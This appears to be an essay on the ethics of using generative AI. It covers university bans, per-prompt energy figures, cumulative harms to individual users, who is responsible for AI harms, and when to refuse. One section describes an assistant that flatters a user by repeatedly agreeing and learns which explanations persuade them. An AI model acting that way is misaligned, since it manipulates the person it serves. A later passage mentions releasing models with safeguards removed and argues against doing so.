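De Fine Licht reports in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025) that more than 27% of leading American research universities discourage the use of generative AI. He examines whether a single university has strong moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict its students' use of it. He considers reasons including carbon emissions, students' privacy and the treatment of workers in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, some of whom have reviewed disturbing material for as little as $1.50 an hour.

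Some arguments for a ban assume that the university's policy affects these harms. De Fine Licht replies that developers build general-purpose models for the whole world, so they would train the same models, with the same workers, even if one university didn't use them. He considers one university's effect on the climate "effectively zero", even on an account like Broome's that counts small chances of harm. Students' use might affect how much water data centres consume, but a ban might not reduce that use, because students could carry on in secret, without the privacy protections of a licensed tool. A permissive policy at Harvard might influence other universities, but he doubts that one at a less prestigious university would.

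He also cites an estimate that AI produces text or images with 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than human labour. This is one of his weaker points, because a student who uses AI to finish an essay early still heats her room, so the AI's emissions add to hers rather than replace them.

Others argue that taking part in a harmful practice is wrong even if it changes nothing. De Fine Licht answers that exploitation isn't an essential part of AI, because developers could pay their workers properly. A university could also use AI while pressing for better conditions, and it would be no disaster if every university did the same. He adds that computers contain minerals from harmful mines, so a university that banned AI on these grounds would have to give up computers too, to be consistent. Even if the argument were sound, the university would face a dilemma, because a ban could also harm its students'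 education.

The best reply is that these arguments defeat a ban but not milder limits. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimate that a modelled Australian university with 20,000 students currently uses about 17.3 megawatt-hours of electricity a year on AI, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1. That is less than two average American households use, and the resulting emissions equal about 0.1% of the indirect emissions that such universities typically report. A ban would save very little electricity relative to what the university would lose.

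However, if staff can use a smaller model for simple tasks and get equally good results, even a small saving is worth having. The same university's total rises to about 287 megawatt-hours in a scenario with heavy use in 2030. The comparison with computers doesn't count against this kind of limit either, because a duty to reduce harm when doing so is easy would lead a university to keep its laptops for longer, which is not an absurd result.

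De Fine Licht also concedes that universities could achieve more by acting together. AI companies want them as customers and recruit their graduates, so he thinks universities plausibly have a responsibility to work against exploitation. This is close to Kahn's duty to organise. But he presents such pressure as an alternative to restricting AI, when the two may depend on each other, since universities that would keep buying AI whatever the companies did would have little bargaining power.

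### What a text query uses

A user who decides not to send a text prompt to an AI model typically saves little electricity. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds. This is Google's measurement of its own service, and it includes the chips, idle machines and cooling, but not training or the user's own device.

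Google has an interest in a low figure, but others have reached similar ones. Bahi compares five estimates for ordinary production chatbots, including Google's, and they range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Ostrovsky adds a share of the energy used to develop the model and gets about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message. Some much higher estimates don't account for how companies run models in practice, for example by processing many requests together. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), this omission overstated energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

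By Google's figure, someone who sends 20 prompts a day uses about 1.75 kWh a year. Heating a litre of water from room temperature to boiling takes at least 0.093 kWh, so giving up the prompts for a year would save about as much electricity as boiling 19 fewer litres of water.

The median is a poor guide to total use, though, because a few requests use far more than the rest. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 58% of the electricity. The table gives Bahi's estimates for several tasks and how long a 100-watt television could run on the same energy.

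| Task | Energy | Television time |
|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 12 seconds |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 3 minutes |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The last two figures are very uncertain. Estimates for a video range from 4 to 944 Wh, and the figure for the coding agent comes from one analyst's estimate based on his own usage records. If that estimate is roughly right, skipping one pointless agent task saves more energy than giving up 400 short questions.

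The difference between short answers and agent tasks remains when everyone's use is added together. A billion short answers a day would draw about 14 megawatts on average, by Bahi's calculation, or 0.02% of the power that all data centres are likely to use in 2026. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, those tasks would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all those data centres. The question "What if everyone did that?" therefore gives almost no reason to avoid short questions, but it does give a good reason not to waste agents' work.

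Greater efficiency alone may not solve the problem. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year, but total use of AI is growing fast. Garland and Heneghan calculate that if models became eight times as efficient by 2030, the university in their heavy-use scenario would still need about twice as much electricity as now.

Large customers can also choose where their electricity comes from. A university negotiating a contract can ask which data centre will process its queries, which an individual usually can't find out. Electricity from an even mix of coal and gas causes about 30 times the emissions of the same amount from a low-carbon supply. Some harms are also local. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after the developer xAI installed gas turbines for a nearby data centre.

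### Harm that builds up in one person

Some harms might build up within one person's use of AI, rather than across many people as electricity use does. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term "accumulative AI risk" in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* to mean risks that develop through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. They think safety researchers neglect these risks because the researchers focus on single bad answers and dramatic catastrophes.

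In one example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and would pass a safety check. But over many conversations, the assistant may keep agreeing, learn which explanations the person accepts, and make it harder for them to consider other views. The person may also reveal more and more about themselves, which a company could exploit to influence them.

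Li and colleagues say their position paper doesn't establish that such harm occurs. They use research on social media to decide what to investigate, and the chatbot studies they cite have mixed results. In one, three weeks with a flattering model affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. In another, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but that doesn't show that the extra use caused them.

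If the harm is real, one person's choice makes a difference, because nobody else will have the conversation if that person doesn't. But it is uncertain whether the harm occurs at all, which favours easy precautions over giving up AI. A user can ask for the best case against their own view, turn off the assistant's memory for private matters, or talk to a friend as well as the assistant.

A business that sells an AI companion owes more, because it can choose how the product uses memory and flattery. Li and colleagues want the business to provide evidence about long-term use, which they wouldn't demand for a tool that handles isolated tasks. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns can require sensitive records, so a company shouldn't use safety as an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

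### Does this let companies off?

AI companies benefit when people blame users for the harm their products do. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects to moralising about individual use for this reason. Its examples include proposals for carbon labels on AI products and calls to stop being polite to chatbots. The paper argues that relying on users' self-control is unfair because chatbots suggest follow-up questions to encourage more use. It also cites studies of the climate debate in which talk of personal responsibility crowded out talk of political change.

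The energy figures support part of this objection. If a billion short answers a day draw only 14 megawatts, a campaign against thanking chatbots is a poor use of attention. For harms like this, campaigners should focus on companies and laws, because one rule about default settings or power supplies can affect millions of users at once.

But the objection is about what campaigners should emphasise, and it doesn't show that users owe nothing. Maitra and colleagues themselves accept that users bear some responsibility, and they value collective restraint. Users can also help bring about better rules. Garland and Heneghan recommend that institutions ask AI suppliers for energy data. If enough customers ask, suppliers will have to develop ways to measure their energy use, and a law requiring all of them to publish the figures becomes easier to pass. Such a law would help users see which requests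 are wasteful.

The objection is weak when applied to people who upload altered models. They decide whether to release a model, much as a developer does, so holding them responsible doesn't burden ordinary users.

### When to refuse

Users and businesses, like developers, should refuse to help someone they know is planning serious harm, even if somebody else will.

Nobody should upload a copy of a model without its safeguards if the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Qualified researchers would lose little, because they can remove the refusals privately. The same applies to a model that can find software flaws, as long as no equally capable copy without safeguards is in circulation. Once many such copies are circulating, another upload does little harm, though it seldom does much good.

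A business should refuse to launch a product whose risks it can't reduce to an acceptable level. For example, it should not launch a service that writes a working attack on any website a customer names unless it can check who controls the site. A large buyer should turn down a contract if the developer would build a dangerous model only because of that order. An ordinary subscriber's purchase almost never decides whether a model gets built. But if others are already boycotting a product and the boycott has a realistic chance of success, fairness gives the subscriber a reason to join.

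In most other cases, restraint is enough. The student can keep asking questions, as long as she doesn't have an agent write a report that nobody will read. The university can buy its 20,000 accounts after asking where the electricity comes from, and the shop can offer its summaries only to visitors who press the button.
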